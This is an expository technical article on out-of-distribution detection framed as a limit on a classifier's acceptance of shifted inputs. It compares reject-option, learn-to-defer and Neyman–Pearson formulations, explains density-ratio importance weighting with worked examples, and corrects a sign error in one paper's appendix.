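# Out-of-distribution detection as a constraint on a classifier's rejection rate, estimated with density-ratio weights

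## Classifiers that may decline to answer, and inputs from a changed distribution

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a classifier's training data. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of an aeroplane as one or the other, sometimes with high confidence. One remedy is to let the classifier decline to answer. Whoever deploys it can then require it to decline most OOD inputs, by setting a constraint on the share of them that it answers. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, list this constraint among seven that a designer may place on a classifier that passes some of its cases to people. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues,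 2023) had already combined research on declining difficult inputs with research on detecting unfamiliar ones, two fields that had mostly developed separately.

### The reject option

A classifier with a reject option consists of a classifier $h$, which picks a label for an input $x$, and a rejection rule $r$, which determines whether the classifier gives that label or declines. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters corrupted by wear and noise. He looked for the system with the lowest expected cost and, alternatively, the one with the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate.

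Chow's first problem puts a fixed price on declining. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0 and a refusal $c$. If the most probable label has probability $\max_y P(y \mid x)$, then answering costs $1 - \max_y P(y \mid x)$ on average. Declining is cheaper exactly when

$$1 - \max_y P(y \mid x) > c,$$

that is, when the chance of error exceeds the cost of declining. This is Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a case with two classes and $c = 0.2$. The classifier answers "positive" when the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, answers "negative" when it is below 0.2, and declines in between. At a probability of 0.7, answering would cost 0.3 on average against 0.2 for declining, so the classifier declines. At 0.88 it answers, and it would answer in the same way at 0.96, so the rule needs no exact probability, only the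 side of the threshold on which it falls. With two classes $c$ has to be below one half for the option to matter, since the better of two labels is never wrong more than half the time.

Often nobody can name the price of a refusal, but everybody knows how many refusals the organisation can handle. A post office with staff to read 500 smudged envelopes a day has a capacity and no obvious $c$. The natural formulation is then a budget $b$ on the share of inputs that the classifier may decline:

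$$\min_{h,r}\ P\big(y \neq h(x),\, r(x) = 0\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big(r(x) = 1\big) \le b,$$

where $r(x) = 1$ means that the classifier declines. Narasimhan and colleagues call this problem selective classification; the names "learning to reject" and "learning with abstention" are also in use. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow had already derived the best classifier for both the price and the budget, yet later research concentrated on the price.

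*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) compares a fixed penalty for abstaining, a limit on abstention, and a third formulation, in which the classifier answers as many inputs as it can while keeping its error rate on the answered ones under a guaranteed level. The 2021 preprint of the same title contains a proof that all three lead to the same prediction strategy. A person who sets a limit on abstention therefore still ends up with a threshold on uncertainty, and the limit determines where that threshold lies.

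Learning to defer differs from both in what happens after a refusal. The input goes to a human expert, whose answer $m$ may itself be wrong. Charusaie and Samadi write the loss on one input as

$$r(x)\,\ell_H(y, m) + \big(1 - r(x)\big)\,\ell_{AI}\big(y, h(x)\big),$$

where $\ell_H$ is the loss from the expert's answer and $\ell_{AI}$ the loss from the classifier's. The cost of declining now varies from input to input. Suppose that a classifier has a 25% chance of error on a certain scan and the radiologist a 30% chance: if accuracy is all that counts, the classifier should keep the case, however unsure it is. Experts have limited time, so a budget on deferrals is common here as well. A limit on how often the classifier answers unfamiliar inputs takes the same form in all these settings, because it depends only on whether the classifier answers and not on who deals with the inputs it declines.

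Chow's rule does not provide that kind of protection by itself. Its probabilities describe how labels are distributed among inputs like those in the training data, so they don't indicate whether a given input resembles that data.

### Scores, thresholds and the false positive rate

Research under the name of OOD detection began around 2017, mostly on images. The usual detector computes a score $S(x)$ that is meant to be high for familiar inputs, and accepts an input when the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. The earliest baseline takes the score from the classifier itself. A classifying network produces one raw number $f_i(x)$ for each class $i$, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive values that add up to 1:

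$$S_i(x; T) = \frac{\exp(f_i(x)/T)}{\sum_j \exp(f_j(x)/T)}.$$

With $T = 1$, the largest of these values is the maximum softmax probability, or the network's confidence. The baseline relies on the tendency of trained networks to be more confident on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which widens that gap without retraining. ODIN raises the temperature $T$, in one experiment to 1,000, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the top score. The shift tends to raise that score more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

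Researchers commonly compare detectors by their "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", or FPR95. *In or Out?* (2023) defines it as the fraction of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold $\tau$ is set so that it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better. The positive class here is the in-distribution class, so a "false positive" is an OOD input that the detector accepts. Liang and colleagues used this convention, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still does.

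Other work reverses this convention. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), the OOD examples are the positive class, so the threshold is set to detect 95% of them, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs wrongly flagged as OOD. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points to studies that cite one another while switching between the two conventions without explanation. An FPR95 of 10% can therefore mean that a tenth of OOD inputs are accepted or that a tenth of ordinary inputs are rejected, depending on which class is positive.

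Confidence can also fail as a score in a way that better training does not fix. Narasimhan and colleagues give an example in which the known classes are all equally likely for every input. Suppose the known classes are cats and dogs, and aeroplanes were absent from training. One image has a 1% chance of showing an aeroplane and another has a 99% chance, with the remaining probability split evenly between cat and dog in each case. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs assigns each of them a probability of 0.5 for both images. Its confidence is therefore the same for both, and no threshold on confidence can separate them.

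### New classes and changed inputs

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), distinguishes semantic shift from covariate shift. In a semantic shift, the new inputs belong to classes that were not in the training data, as when users upload selfies to a food classifier. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same and only the inputs change, for instance from photographs of food to sketches of it.

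Operators usually want a classifier to decline the selfies and label the sketches correctly. Yang and colleagues therefore describe semantic shift as the main concern of OOD detection and treat covariate shift mostly as a test of how well a classifier generalises. They allow exceptions in medical imaging and where privacy is at stake. In these settings, a cautious operator may want answers only on inputs that match the training distribution, so a change of scanner can be reason enough to decline.

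Benchmarks often mix the two kinds of shift. *OpenOOD* (2022), a collection of tests for detectors, separates "near" OOD sets, which differ from the training data only in their classes, from "far" sets, which also differ plainly in style. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) adds a "full-spectrum" setting that combines detection with generalisation, so a detector must tolerate changes of style while catching new classes. All the methods compared performed considerably worse in this setting.

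With a limit on the rejection rate, the distinction between the two kinds of shift depends on the designer's choice of the other distribution. Both kinds change the distribution of inputs, so either one affects a rate measured over inputs. The limit makes no exception for inputs that the classifier would have labelled correctly, so a designer who includes sketches of food in the other distribution is asking the classifier to decline them.

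### Two distributions and three rates

Call the distribution of inputs on which the classifier trained $P$, the training distribution, and the distribution of inputs that it should mostly decline $Q$, the shifted distribution. The rejection rule $r$ assigns to each input a probability between 0 and 1 that the classifier declines it. A value of 0.3 means that the classifier declines such an input three times in ten, and a rule that never randomises uses only 0 and 1. Writing $\mathbb{E}_P$ and $\mathbb{E}_Q$ for averages over inputs from $P$ and from $Q$, the three rates of interest are:

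- the false rejection rate $\mathbb{E}_P[r]$, the share of inputs from $P$ that the classifier declines;
- the shifted rejection rate $\mathbb{E}_Q[r]$, the share of inputs from $Q$ that it declines;
- the shifted acceptance rate $\mathbb{E}_Q[1-r]$, the share of inputs from $Q$ that it answers.

The last two add up to 1. When the in-distribution class is positive, FPR95 is the shifted acceptance rate at a false rejection rate of 5%. When the shifted class is positive, it is the false rejection rate at a shifted acceptance rate of 5%.

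The rate under $P$ does not constrain the rates under $Q$. One of the networks Liang and colleagues tested was a Wide ResNet, a common type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It labelled about 80% of the test photographs correctly. The table converts the percentages they reported for the plain confidence baseline into counts per 1,000 images, with the threshold set to keep 95% of the CIFAR-100 photographs.

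| Source of 1,000 images | Answered | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs ($P$) | 950 | 50 |
| Photographs of scenes, reduced in size (one choice of $Q$) | 822 | 178 |
| Random Gaussian noise (another choice of $Q$) | 992 | 8 |

The rule rejects only one familiar photograph in twenty, which is acceptable judged on $P$ alone, but it accepts more than four fifths of the scenes and accepts random noise more often than new photographs of the kind it trained on. The same architecture with the same score, trained on the ten-class set CIFAR-10, accepted only 0.3% of the noise at the same 5% false rejection rate. ODIN reduced the CIFAR-100 network's acceptance rate from 99.2% to 1.0% for noise, but only from 82.2% to 56.5% for the scenes. These results are from 2017 and the baseline was the simplest available, so they are no guide to current detectors, but they show how much the shifted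 acceptance rate can change while the false rejection rate stays fixed.

Aggregate measures can hide the problem. Suppose that 5% of inputs are noise and the rest are CIFAR-100 photographs. Of 1,000 inputs, the classifier then declines about 48, nearly all of them photographs. It meets an overall rejection budget of 5% while answering practically all the noise. Another common summary, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input. An uninformative score gets 50%. In the noise case, the confidence score got a respectable 84.3% because the noise images scored below most photographs, but they still scored above the threshold, which only the least confident 5% of photographs fell below.

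### Why state a limit on a rate

These cases are a reason to state the requirement under $Q$ directly, for example that the classifier answer at most 5% of such inputs. A threshold only has meaning for a particular score. At a temperature of 1,000, the softmax values of a ten-class network typically all lie close to 0.1, so a threshold of 0.9 that was sensible at temperature 1 would reject everything. A limit of 5% on the share of inputs from $Q$ that are answered means the same thing for any score or retrained network, and an outside auditor with a sample from $Q$ can check it by counting. A limit also removes the need to assign a loss to a confident answer on a meaningless input, which is at least as hard as assigning one to a refusal. It can be combined with other requirements of the same form, such as the budget for expert time or the fairness conditions that Charusaie and Samadi list.

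A limit also has drawbacks. Where $P$ and $Q$ overlap heavily, a strict limit can force the classifier to decline a large part of its ordinary work, and one cannot tell this from the 5% figure alone. Someone who knows the relative costs of the errors would do better to use them. A more basic problem is that the limit depends on $Q$, the distribution of the inputs that training left out, and Narasimhan and colleagues observe that one can rarely expect ready access to it.

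Partial knowledge of $Q$ can still be useful, particularly of how it differs from $P$. The density ratio $w$ of an input is its density under $Q$ divided by its density under $P$. Suppose that night images make up 2% of a road camera's training images and 40% of the images from a new site, and that night images are distributed the same way in both sets, as are day images. Each night image then has a density ratio of 20, and each day image a ratio of about 0.6. One can weight the training images by these ratios and use them in place of the new images to estimate how often the classifier would decline at the new site.

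## Ways to state out-of-distribution detection as a constraint

Ways to require a classifier to decline inputs from a shifted distribution $Q$ differ in what the designer minimises and what the designer limits. Some also depend on the OOD share $\pi$, the fraction of inputs in use that come from $Q$, so that inputs in use follow the mixture $(1-\pi)P + \pi Q$, where $P$ is the training distribution. Below, $e(x)$ is the probability that the classifier's label for an input $x$ from $P$ is wrong, so the share of inputs from $P$ that the classifier answers wrongly is $\mathbb{E}_P[e(1-r)]$.

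### Rate constraints

A rate constraint is a limit on how often a classifier gives some output on a chosen data set. Goh, Cotter and colleagues (2016), in *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints*, proposed training classifiers under such limits. A shop that can afford to post a catalogue to a tenth of its customers, for example, can require its classifier to select 10% of them. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, introduced the name "rate constraint" and a general definition. If $p^+(D)$ is the share of a data set $D$ that a yes-or-no classifier labels positive, and $p^-(D)$ the share that it labels negative, a rate constraint has the form

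$$\sum_k \alpha_k\, p^+(D_k) + \beta_k\, p^-(D_k) \le \kappa,$$

where the designer chooses the data sets $D_k$, the non-negative coefficients and the limit $\kappa$. Limits on false positives, minimum levels of recall and several fairness conditions all fit this form.

Answering or declining is also a yes-or-no decision. If "answer" is the positive class and $D_Q$ is a sample of inputs from $Q$, then $p^+(D_Q) \le \delta$ limits the shifted acceptance rate. Checking this constraint requires no labels, and Goh and colleagues note that unlabelled examples are often easy to collect in large numbers. Not needing labels matters even more for OOD detection, because a photograph of an aeroplane has no correct label when the only classes are "cat" and "dog".

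One could instead add a penalty to the training loss for every input from $Q$ that the classifier answers, but the designer then has to find the right weight for the penalty. Cotter and colleagues observe that the weights of several penalties can interact in unexpected ways, especially when the goals concern different data sets. A constraint such as 80% recall in India means the same thing however many other constraints the classifier has to meet.

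Sometimes no penalty for deferring produces the desired deferral rate. Charusaie and Samadi describe a case in which the expert is always right and the classifier can only guess between two equally likely labels. Deferring every input is optimal if the penalty is below 0.5, and deferring none is optimal if it is above 0.5. At 0.5 all rules have the same expected loss, so the penalty doesn't determine how many inputs go to the expert. A designer who can defer at most 20% of inputs could defer a random fifth of them and reduce the error rate from 50% to 40%, but no penalty makes that rule the only optimal one.

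### Limiting acceptance under Q or refusals under P

Charusaie and Samadi place the limit on the shifted acceptance rate and minimise the deferral loss on ordinary inputs:

$$\min_{h,r}\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[r\,\ell_H + (1-r)\,\ell_{AI}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_Q[1-r] \le \delta.$$

The expert's loss, $\ell_H$, and the classifier's loss, $\ell_{AI}$, count only under $P$, and the limit applies only under $Q$. In their appendix, they mistakenly convert the constraint for their general solution using the share of inputs from $Q$ that the classifier declines, rather than the share it answers. Keeping the declined share below 5% would force the classifier to answer at least 95% of $Q$, the opposite of what they intend.

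A classifier that declines everything satisfies this constraint for any $\delta$, even zero, so the objective has to penalise refusals. Under the deferral loss, declining everything gives a loss equal to the expert's error on $P$, and keeping the cases that the classifier handles better than the expert lowers it. If the expert never errs, deferring everything is optimal. Declining everything is also optimal if we remove the expert and minimise only $\mathbb{E}_P[e(1-r)]$, because the loss is then zero. A fixed penalty for each refusal, or an upper limit on the false rejection rate, prevents this.

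The Neyman–Pearson form has such a budget and minimises the shifted acceptance rate:

$$\min_r\ \mathbb{E}_Q[1-r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_P[r] \le b.$$

This formulation is named after Neyman and Pearson, whose statistical tests limit the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis and maximise the probability of rejecting a false one. Here the hypothesis is that the input came from $P$, and rejecting it means declining to answer. Narasimhan and colleagues define OOD detection this way. The classifier $h$, which picks the label, does not appear in the problem, so its accuracy has no effect on which rejection rule is best.

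### When the two forms give the same trade-off

Each budget $b$ has a lowest achievable shifted acceptance rate, and plotting that rate against $b$ gives a trade-off curve. Fixing $\delta$ and minimising the false rejection rate gives the same curve with the axes exchanged.

The road camera example shows how unfavourable this curve can be. Night images make up 2% of the training images and 40% of the images at the new site. The two distributions differ only in their proportions of day and night images, so the best rule declines night images first. With a false rejection budget of 5%, it can decline all the night images and about 3% of the day images, but the classifier still answers 58% of the new site's images. Reducing that figure to 5% would mean declining about 92% of the images from $P$.

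The formulation of Charusaie and Samadi traces this curve only under a special condition. If the expert's chance of error on $x$ is $e_H(x)$, the average deferral loss, counting each error as 1, is

$$\mathbb{E}_P[e] + \mathbb{E}_P\big[r\,(e_H - e)\big].$$

If the classifier is better than the expert by the same margin $k$ on every input, the second term is $k\,\mathbb{E}_P[r]$, and with the classifier fixed, minimising the loss is the same as minimising the false rejection rate. A fixed penalty for each rejection has the same effect if the classifier is equally accurate on every ordinary input and its error rate is below that penalty.

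Usually some inputs are harder than others. Take a hospital where each refusal costs 0.2 and each wrong answer 1, with three kinds of scan:

| Scan | Share of $P$ | Share of $Q$ | Classifier's error rate under $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90% | 20% | 1% |
| Tilted | 4% | 40% | 1% |
| Grainy | 6% | 40% | 15% |

Let $\delta$ be 60%, so that the classifier must decline at least 40% of the scans from $Q$. Declining the tilted scans does this with the lowest false rejection rate, 4%, at an average cost of 0.026 per scan from $P$. Declining the grainy scans raises the false rejection rate to 6% but lowers the average cost to 0.021, because the classifier often labels them wrongly. Declining the grainy scans is therefore the better choice for a hospital that bears the cost of both errors and refusals. It is a worse detector, however, because the Neyman–Pearson form could use the same 6% false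 rejection rate to bring shifted acceptance down to 47%, by declining all the tilted scans and a third of the grainy ones.

### Formulations that depend on the OOD share

Both kinds of refusal can also share a budget. Narasimhan and colleagues define selective classification with OOD detection, or SCOD, as the problem

$$\min_{h,r}\ (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_P[e(1-r)] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_Q[1-r]$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_P[r] + \pi\,\mathbb{E}_Q[r] \le b.$$

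The weight $\alpha$ sets how serious it is to answer an input from $Q$, compared with answering an ordinary input wrongly. The budget covers all refusals once the classifier is in use, which suits a team with fixed hours for reviewing cases.

The OOD share determines whether such a budget is large enough to decline every input from $Q$. If $\pi$ is 30% and $b$ is 20%, even a perfect detector can decline only two thirds of them. If $\pi$ is 1%, the classifier can decline all of them and about 19% of the ordinary inputs with the same budget.

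Narasimhan and colleagues also give a version with prices in place of the budget:

$$(1-c_{in}-c_{out})\,\mathbb{E}_P[e(1-r)] + c_{in}\,\mathbb{E}_P[r] + c_{out}\,\mathbb{E}_Q[1-r].$$

Setting $c_{out}$ to zero gives ordinary selective classification, and setting $c_{in} + c_{out} = 1$ removes the classifier's accuracy from the problem, leaving only OOD detection. The OOD share $\pi$ does not appear in this expression, but the right values of $c_{in}$ and $c_{out}$ depend on it. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ on the rejection budget, each acceptance under $Q$ has a weight of $\alpha - \lambda\pi$ before rescaling. As $\pi$ grows, rejecting inputs from $Q$ uses more of the budget and becomes less worthwhile. If $\lambda\pi$ exceeds $\alpha$, the weight is negative, and it is better to use the budget to reject difficult inputs from $P$.

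Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, set out three further models. The cost-based model assigns a cost $\varepsilon_1$ to declining an ordinary input, $\varepsilon_2$ to answering an OOD input and a smaller cost $\varepsilon_3$ to declining an OOD input. The designer minimises the average cost over the mixture:

$$(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[e(1-r) + \varepsilon_1 r\big] + \pi\,\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\varepsilon_2(1-r) + \varepsilon_3 r\big].$$

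Accepting an input from $Q$ has a weight of $(\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_3)\,\pi/(1-\pi)$ relative to the ordinary inputs. If $\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_3=10$, this weight is about 0.1 when 1% of inputs are OOD and about 1.1 when 10% are. Errors and refusals can also be hard to measure on the same scale. For example, a program that guesses people's ages makes errors in years, while a refusal may take minutes of somebody's time.

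The bounded TPR-FPR model replaces the costs with two limits:

$$\min_{h,r}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_P[e(1-r)]}{\mathbb{E}_P[1-r]} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_P[r] \le b \ \text{ and } \ \mathbb{E}_Q[1-r] \le \delta.$$

In-distribution inputs are the positive class, so the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of $P$ that the classifier answers, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the shifted acceptance rate. The fraction is the selective risk, the error rate on ordinary inputs that the classifier answers. The budget $b$ prevents the classifier from declining everything, but it can also make the problem unsolvable. For the road camera, no rule satisfies both $b = 5\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, however good the score.

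The third model, bounded precision-recall, keeps the budget on false rejections and replaces the limit on shifted acceptance with a minimum precision. Precision is the share of answered inputs that come from $P$:

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_P[1-r]}{(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_P[1-r] + \pi\,\mathbb{E}_Q[1-r]}.$$

Suppose that a classifier answers 95% of ordinary inputs and has to reach 95% precision, meaning that at least 95% of the inputs it answers are ordinary. If half of all inputs are OOD, it may answer at most 5% of the OOD inputs. If only 5% of all inputs are OOD, it may answer 95% of the OOD inputs, so declining 5% of all inputs at random would meet the constraint. Precision therefore measures detection poorly when OOD inputs are rare. It is also harder to guarantee from a sample because, as Cotter and colleagues point out, the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages.

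Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, again use a weighted sum of selective risk and shifted acceptance, but they limit only the false rejection rate. They prefer this to limiting all rejections because $\pi$ is usually unknown and can change over time.

| Formulation | Minimised | Limited | Needs $\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on shifted acceptance | Deferral loss under $P$ | Acceptance under $Q$ | No |
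| Neyman–Pearson | Acceptance under $Q$ | Refusals under $P$ | No |
| Budget on all refusals | Errors under $P$ plus acceptance under $Q$, weighted | Refusals in the mixture | Yes |
| Cost-based | Average cost in the mixture | Nothing | Yes |
| Bounded TPR-FPR | Selective risk under $P$ | Refusals under $P$, acceptance under $Q$ | No |
| Bounded precision-recall | Selective risk under $P$ | Refusals under $P$, precision in the mixture | Yes |
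| Weighted sum with a limit on false rejections | Selective risk under $P$ plus acceptance under $Q$, weighted | Refusals under $P$ | No |

Despite these differences, the optimal rules combine the classifier's uncertainty with the density ratio, except in the Neyman–Pearson form, which needs only the density ratio.

### The limit applies to one named distribution

All these formulations require the designer to name $Q$. A classifier that learns to recognise and decline aeroplanes can satisfy a 5% limit for aeroplanes while answering every photograph of a boat. The acceptance rates under $Q$ and another distribution $Q'$ can differ by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs. If $Q$ and $Q'$ have no inputs in common, this distance is 1, and the limit under $Q$ gives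 no information about the acceptance rate under $Q'$.

Combining many sources into one $Q$ only partly solves the problem. If $Q$ contains 20 sources in equal shares, a classifier can answer every input from one source, decline all the rest and still meet a 5% limit. Separate limits for each source prevent this. Goh and colleagues give a similar example that requires at least 90% recall on each of 50 small data sets from 50 countries. Each added limit can increase how many ordinary inputs the classifier must decline, and if false rejections are also limited, there may be no classifier that meets every limit.

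The type of shift also matters. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) tested deferral methods on photographs of the retina, after adding blur to some and noise to others. Most models handled blurred images much like clean ones, but noise harmed performance more noticeably. Methods that learn when to defer became more sensitive to their cost settings on the altered images. A cost setting that works on ordinary images therefore does not reliably control deferrals after a shift.

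Franc and colleagues prove in their 2024 paper that a learner with only a sample from $P$ cannot avoid naming $Q$ by preparing for every possible shift. They require the learner to come close to the best achievable risk, with high probability, for every choice of $P$ and $Q$. No amount of data from $P$ is enough unless all the classifiers available to the learner share the same rejection rule, because the best rule can depend on $Q$ and the sample contains no information about $Q$. The result does not rule out success under assumptions about $Q$ or with samples from it, as in PQ-learning, where the learner also receives unlabelled inputs from $Q$.

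### The expert may be wrong on Q

A limit on shifted acceptance determines how many inputs from $Q$ go to the expert, whether or not the expert can handle them. For new classes, this often doesn't reduce accuracy. A classifier whose only labels are cat and dog is certain to mislabel an aeroplane, so sending that input to an expert can't lower accuracy.

When the classes stay the same and only the appearance of the inputs changes, deferring can increase the number of errors. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 10% of the inputs from $Q$ and the expert on 30%, with errors spread evenly. If the classifier answered all of 1,000 such inputs, it would make 100 errors. Under a 5% limit, it answers 50 and defers 950 to the expert, for a total of about 290 errors. The objective of Charusaie and Samadi leaves out this increase because it includes the expert's errors only under $P$.

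To account for the expert's errors, the designer could add the loss on $Q$ to the objective. That would require correct labels for inputs from $Q$ and the expert's answers to them, whereas the rate constraint needs only the inputs. To decide when to decline under a shift, *Know When to Abstain* (2025) instead compares the distribution of inputs that the classifier labels correctly with the distribution of those it labels wrongly, without separating errors on familiar inputs from errors on unfamiliar ones. This suits a designer who wants the food classifier to answer sketches whenever it can label them correctly, but one who wants a classifier to decline every input from an untested scanner still needs a limit on the acceptance rate.

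## The shifted rejection rate as a weighted average over training inputs

A designer who knows the density ratio $w$ can compute rates under $Q$ by weighting inputs drawn only from $P$, as in the road camera example. Statisticians call this step a change of measure and the method importance weighting.

### The identity and its sample version

Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the densities of $P$ and $Q$, so that $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$. Assume full overlap: $p(x)$ is positive wherever $q(x)$ is. Without overlap, an average over $P$ misses part of $Q$. The shifted rejection rate is then

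$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_Q[r] &= \int r(x)\,q(x)\,dx \\
&= \int r(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)\,dx \\
&= \int w(x)\,r(x)\,p(x)\,dx \\
&= \mathbb{E}_P[w\,r].
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the definition of an average under $Q$. The second multiplies and divides by $p(x)$, the third substitutes $w(x)$ for the ratio, and the last is the definition of an average under $P$. The same steps work for any function of the input, so replacing $r$ with $1-r$ gives the shifted acceptance rate:

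$$\mathbb{E}_Q[1-r] = \mathbb{E}_P[w\,(1-r)].$$

A rule that rejects every input has $r = 1$ throughout, so the identity gives $\mathbb{E}_P[w] = 1$. Because the weights average 1 under $P$, the two weighted rates add up to 1.

With $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ drawn from $P$, the designer replaces each average under $P$ with an average over the sample:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,r(x_i), \qquad \hat{A} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\big(1-r(x_i)\big).$$

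Here $\hat{R}$ estimates the shifted rejection rate and $\hat{A}$ the shifted acceptance rate. Both estimates are unbiased if the sample did not influence the rule. A rule may treat the inputs it was fitted to differently from new ones, so it is safer to compute the estimates on held-out training data.

Suppose that all inputs fall into three cells, with the following shares:

| Cell | Share of $P$ | Share of $Q$ | Weight $w$ | Inputs per 1,000 from $P$ | Count after weighting |
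|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1/6 | 600 | 100 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 | 100 | 600 |

If a rule declines the third cell and answers the other two, counting directly under $Q$ gives a rejection rate of 0.6 and an acceptance rate of $0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4$. Weighting the inputs from $P$ gives the same rates, with $0.1 \times 6 = 0.6$ for rejection and $0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{6} + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.4$ for acceptance. The false rejection rate is only 0.1. If the rule also declines half of the second cell at random, both methods give a shifted rejection rate of $0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75$.

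A real sample rarely contains the cells in exactly these proportions. If 1,000 inputs include 590 from the first cell, 300 from the second and 110 from the third, the original rule has $\hat{R} = 0.66$ and $\hat{A} \approx 0.398$. These add up to 1.058, the average weight in the sample. With a limit of 0.36 on the acceptance rate, the rule would pass if we used $1 - \hat{R} = 0.34$ but fail if we used $\hat{A}$. Dividing both estimates by the average weight makes them add up to 1, with a rejection rate of about 0.624 and an acceptance rate of about 0.376. The size of such errors depends on how much the weights vary.

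### The embedding function

Charusaie and Samadi write all their constraints as averages under $P$, so that one method can handle several at once. For each constraint they define an embedding function $\psi(x)$, a vector that lists how much each possible output would contribute to the constraint at the input $x$. A classifier with $L$ labels has $L+1$ possible outputs, one for each label and one for rejection. If $f_j(x)$ is the probability that the system produces output $j$, the constraint is

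$$\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{L+1} f_j(x)\,\psi_j(x)\Big] \le \delta.$$

The last probability, $f_{L+1}(x)$, is the rejection rule $r(x)$. Rejection needs only one entry because Charusaie and Samadi require that the label the classifier would have given has no effect on the constraint once the system has deferred an input. Where a contribution depends on the true label or the expert's answer, the entry is the average of that contribution given $x$.

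For a budget on deferrals the vector is $(0, \dots, 0, 1)$, since each deferral uses one unit of the budget and labels use none. For the shifted rejection rate it is

$$\psi(x) = \big(0, \dots, 0, w(x)\big).$$

The deferral budget is the special case in which $Q$ equals $P$ and every weight is 1. Suppose a system with the labels "cat" and "dog" answers "cat" with probability 0.5, answers "dog" with probability 0.2 and declines with probability 0.3. With these probabilities, an input from the third cell above contributes $0.3 \times 6 = 1.8$ to the shifted rejection rate, and an input from the first cell contributes 0.05. A single contribution can exceed 1, but the average over $P$ is at most 1.

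The same kind of weight appears in their fairness constraints. Demographic parity compares how often the system gives a positive answer in two groups of people. The vector for this constraint contains the ratio $\Pr(A=1 \mid x)/\Pr(A=1)$, where $A = 1$ means a person belongs to the first group. By Bayes' rule, this is the density ratio between that group and the whole population. If the group makes up 20% of the population and 60% of people with certain features belong to it, those features have a weight of 3. A rate within the group is therefore a rate under another distribution $Q$, the distribution of inputs in that group. Members of the group are already in the training data, whereas inputs from an OOD source usually are not.

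*Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2025) uses a similar framework. For each constraint, it assigns a value to every output, including rejection, and requires the average value to be at most zero. Its examples cover fairness, abstention and changes from an earlier classifier's answers, but a limit $\delta$ on shifted acceptance fits the same form. Because the bound is zero, $\delta$ has to be included in the values. Each label gets $w(x) - \delta$ and rejection gets $-\delta$, so the average is $\mathbb{E}_P[w(1-r)] - \delta$.

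One can also multiply $\delta$ by the weight, so that each label adds $w(x)(1-\delta)$ to the sum and each rejection adds $-\delta\,w(x)$. The two versions have the same average under $P$ because the weights average 1. They can differ in a sample, where the first compares $\hat{A}$ with $\delta$ and the second compares $\hat{A}$ divided by the average weight with $\delta$. In the sample of 1,000 above, these values are 0.398 for the first version and 0.376 for the second.

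### Correcting the sign

The appendix of Charusaie and Samadi has a sign and a bound wrong. Their problem statement requires $\Pr_{out}(r = 0) \le \delta$, but the vector $(0, \dots, 0, w(x))$ represents $\Pr_{out}(r = 1)$, so with the bound $\delta$ it gives $\mathbb{E}_P[w\,r] \le \delta$. A rule that never declines would satisfy this constraint. In the three-cell example with $\delta = 0.2$, the classifier could decline at most a third of the third cell if it declined nothing else.

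The intended constraint follows from the identity in three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_P[w\,(1-r)] &\le \delta \\
1 - \mathbb{E}_P[w\,r] &\le \delta \\
-\mathbb{E}_P[w\,r] &\le \delta - 1.
\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses $\mathbb{E}_P[w] = 1$. Correcting the constraint therefore takes two changes, a minus sign in the vector and a new bound. One can instead put the weight on the labels and keep the bound $\delta$. For $\delta = 0.2$, the three choices have these effects:

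| Embedding function | Bound | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| $(0, \dots, 0, w(x))$, as printed | $0.2$ | Decline at most 20% of $Q$ |
| $(0, \dots, 0, -w(x))$ | $-0.8$ | Decline at least 80% of $Q$ |
| $(w(x), \dots, w(x), 0)$ | $0.2$ | Answer at most 20% of $Q$ |

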